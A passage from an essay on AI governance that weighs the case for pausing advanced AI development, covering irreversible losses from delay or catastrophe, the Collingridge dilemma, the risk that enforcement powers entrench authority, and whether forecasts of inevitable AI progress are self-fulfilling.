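Waiting is attractive because the loss is permanent. Suppose instead that people could switch the AI off after it had done only 50 worth of damage. Proceeding would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50, or 85, which beats even a pause that reveals everything. So two people who agree on every probability can reasonably disagree about a pause if one thinks AI's harms are mostly correctable and the other thinks they are permanent.

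The calculation can't settle their dispute, because nobody knows the real numbers. It does show which numbers to argue about, and k may be the most neglected. A pause could have a high k if researchers use it to test existing models and study how they work. If everyone just waits, k could be near zero, especially if the dangers appear only in models nobody has built yet.

A company would also make this calculation differently from a government. Its shareholders receive part of the benefit of 100, but the most they can lose is the value of their shares, so the company can rationally go ahead even when everyone else would be better off if it waited.

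### Restraint can be irreversible too

A pause would also have permanent effects. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 600,000 more deaths. A pause on stronger models would lead to fewer deaths than this suggests, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest medical gains, such as much longer healthy lives, to come from AI that doesn't exist yet.

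Giving up a line of research for good could mean losing more than anyone can foresee. In *Which Future?* (2026), Michael Nielsen, a physicist who thinks superintelligence could be catastrophic, asks whether humanity should have given up quantum mechanics to avoid nuclear weapons. Doing so would also have meant losing semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology. He argues that any deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. The knowledge that lets a biologist design a virus to deliver a gene therapy also helps someone who wants to start a pandemic, so a ban meant to prevent the pandemic can easily prevent the therapy too.

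The powers that governments would need to enforce a pause could outlast it. Egypt declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and kept it in force until 2012. Expiry dates don't always prevent this. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

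A badly designed pause could bring about the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent. An authority able to inspect every large data centre and switch off any chip would have more control over the economy than any agency today. Forethought warns that leaders in an intelligence explosion would have good reasons to adopt measures such as widespread surveillance, which would help prevent terrible weapons and also keep those leaders in office. Leaders who held such powers for ten years might be able to keep them for another 20.

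That argument is as much about design as about whether to pause. Nielsen thinks societies are already drifting into surveillance as they react to one crisis after another, often under rules written by the police. He would rather build the limits into the technology. Nuclear physicists have worked on methods that let an inspector confirm a warhead is real without learning how it works. A similar method for AI might let an inspector confirm that a data centre was not training a forbidden model without learning anything else about its customers. Nielsen says nobody yet knows how to do this in general. A treaty could also divide the power to switch off chips between rival governments, so that none could use it alone.

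The two kinds of irreversible loss differ in size and likelihood. A few years' delay would certainly cause some loss, but later generations would still get the benefits of AI. Extinction or permanent dictatorship would take those benefits from everyone who came later, but may never happen. People who care mainly about those alive today will give more weight to the loss from delay. The choice is hardest for them if they are old or ill, because AI might save their lives and they have fewer years to lose if it goes wrong.

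### The Collingridge dilemma

If a pause is worth most before the harm is permanent, it should come early, but in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why acting early is hard. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

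Nielsen lists several inventions that were well meant but caused harm: asbestos products, the insecticide DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs. Critics made little headway at first, because the benefits were large and the harms were easy to dispute. Experts can miss something even when they study it closely. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of six megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not react. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

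Kokotajlo's second example illustrates the other half of the dilemma. He imagines that AI companies have grown too profitable for anyone to restrain, and that people wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition.

AI doesn't fit the first half very well, though. People have warned about it for a long time. Kasirzadeh cites the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines coming to dominate humanity, and Alan Turing, who expected intelligent machines to take control eventually. People still disagree about whether the warnings are right and which systems they apply to. This disagreement is harder to fix than ignorance. A new fact about CFCs could change a chemist's mind, but someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible will see each new test result as progress in an ordinary product.

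Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised people to choose technologies they could correct later and to keep alternatives available. For AI, this might mean making sure hospitals can still work without it, or delaying the publication of a model's weights. Such measures make it easier to change course later, and people can support them without agreeing on what will go wrong. However, they cost money every year, and a hospital that pays to keep its old system will look wasteful until it needs that system.

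The dilemma tends to hold, but there are exceptions on both sides. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA before any company depended on it, and governments phased out CFCs long after the whole world had come to depend on them.

### Can believing in the bobsled make it true?

The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. Customers who believe the bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money, and it fails. Jedlička applies this to AI, arguing that people react to a technology according to what they think it will do, and that forecasts of an unstoppable process can help bring one about.

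Kulveit and colleagues describe one way this could happen, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators. Publishers will then struggle to find good ones and buy AI instead, and the students will seem to have been right, even if the AI was never as good as they expected.

Belief can have the same effect on a race between companies. In a stag hunt, where each company does best to match its rival, two companies will both race if they are convinced nobody can stop AI, and both pause if they expect a pause. Either belief will then look correct, even though the companies, the technology and the danger are the same. But if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, expecting a pause won't produce one, so the objection is only as strong as the case that the race is a stag hunt.

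A prediction can also lead people to act in ways that make it false. Jedlička expects the approach of powerful AI to provoke social conflict that might change the technology's course before it arrives. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity". Someone who hears that AI will soon be unstoppable may give up or join a campaign to stop it while there is time. The July letter from AI company employees was closer to the second response.

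Nielsen has a different argument against inevitability. As knowledge advances, the number of possible technologies grows so quickly that people will never invent most of them, so which ones they do invent depends on their choices and institutions. This is convincing about technology in general but less so about AI, because several rich companies have already chosen to build it and have made substantial progress.

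A confident statement that nobody can stop AI also influences what happens, particularly when it comes from the head of an AI company or a government, because it is partly a prediction about the speaker's own behaviour. The bobsled view could still be true, just as a bank rumoured to be insolvent could really be insolvent.

### If the view is true, what should people do?

The answer depends on which version of the view is true. If stopping gets harder each year, the means to stop are worth building now, while they are easiest to use. The same is true if there is a deadline for stopping that has not yet passed. Aguirre, who wants to prevent AGI altogether, reasons this way. If stopping is already impossible, work on inspections and treaties for a halt is wasted, and people should put the effort into steering, as Upadhyaya recommends.

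Since a point of no return can pass unnoticed, people have to choose what to work on without knowing whether stopping is still possible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building a working brake is worth 100 if stopping is still possible and nothing if it isn't, while the same effort spent on steering is worth 20 either way. The brake is the better choice if the chance that stopping is still possible exceeds 20%, so someone could think the bobsled view is probably true and still choose the brake. The threshold rises if steering is worth more, for instance because good safety rules would prevent most of the harm, or if the brake is worth less because governments would probably never use it.

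The choice is also less stark because many measures serve both aims. Auditors who understand a company's models can help enforce a safety rule this year and a pause next year. Good security for model weights keeps them from criminals and, during a pause, stops a rival from continuing development with a stolen model. Forethought wants democratic countries to share control of data centres and the chip supply. This would make it harder for one group to seize power, but the two aims conflict here because more governments would have to agree before anyone could halt development.

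Nielsen often hears that proposals for dealing with superintelligence are unrealistic or too slow. He replies that a serious disaster would change what is realistic, and that people should develop the proposals now so they are ready to use. After an accident, governments may accept burdens they refused a month earlier, but that willingness may not last. If officials only then begin working out how to count chips, the public could easily lose interest before they finish.
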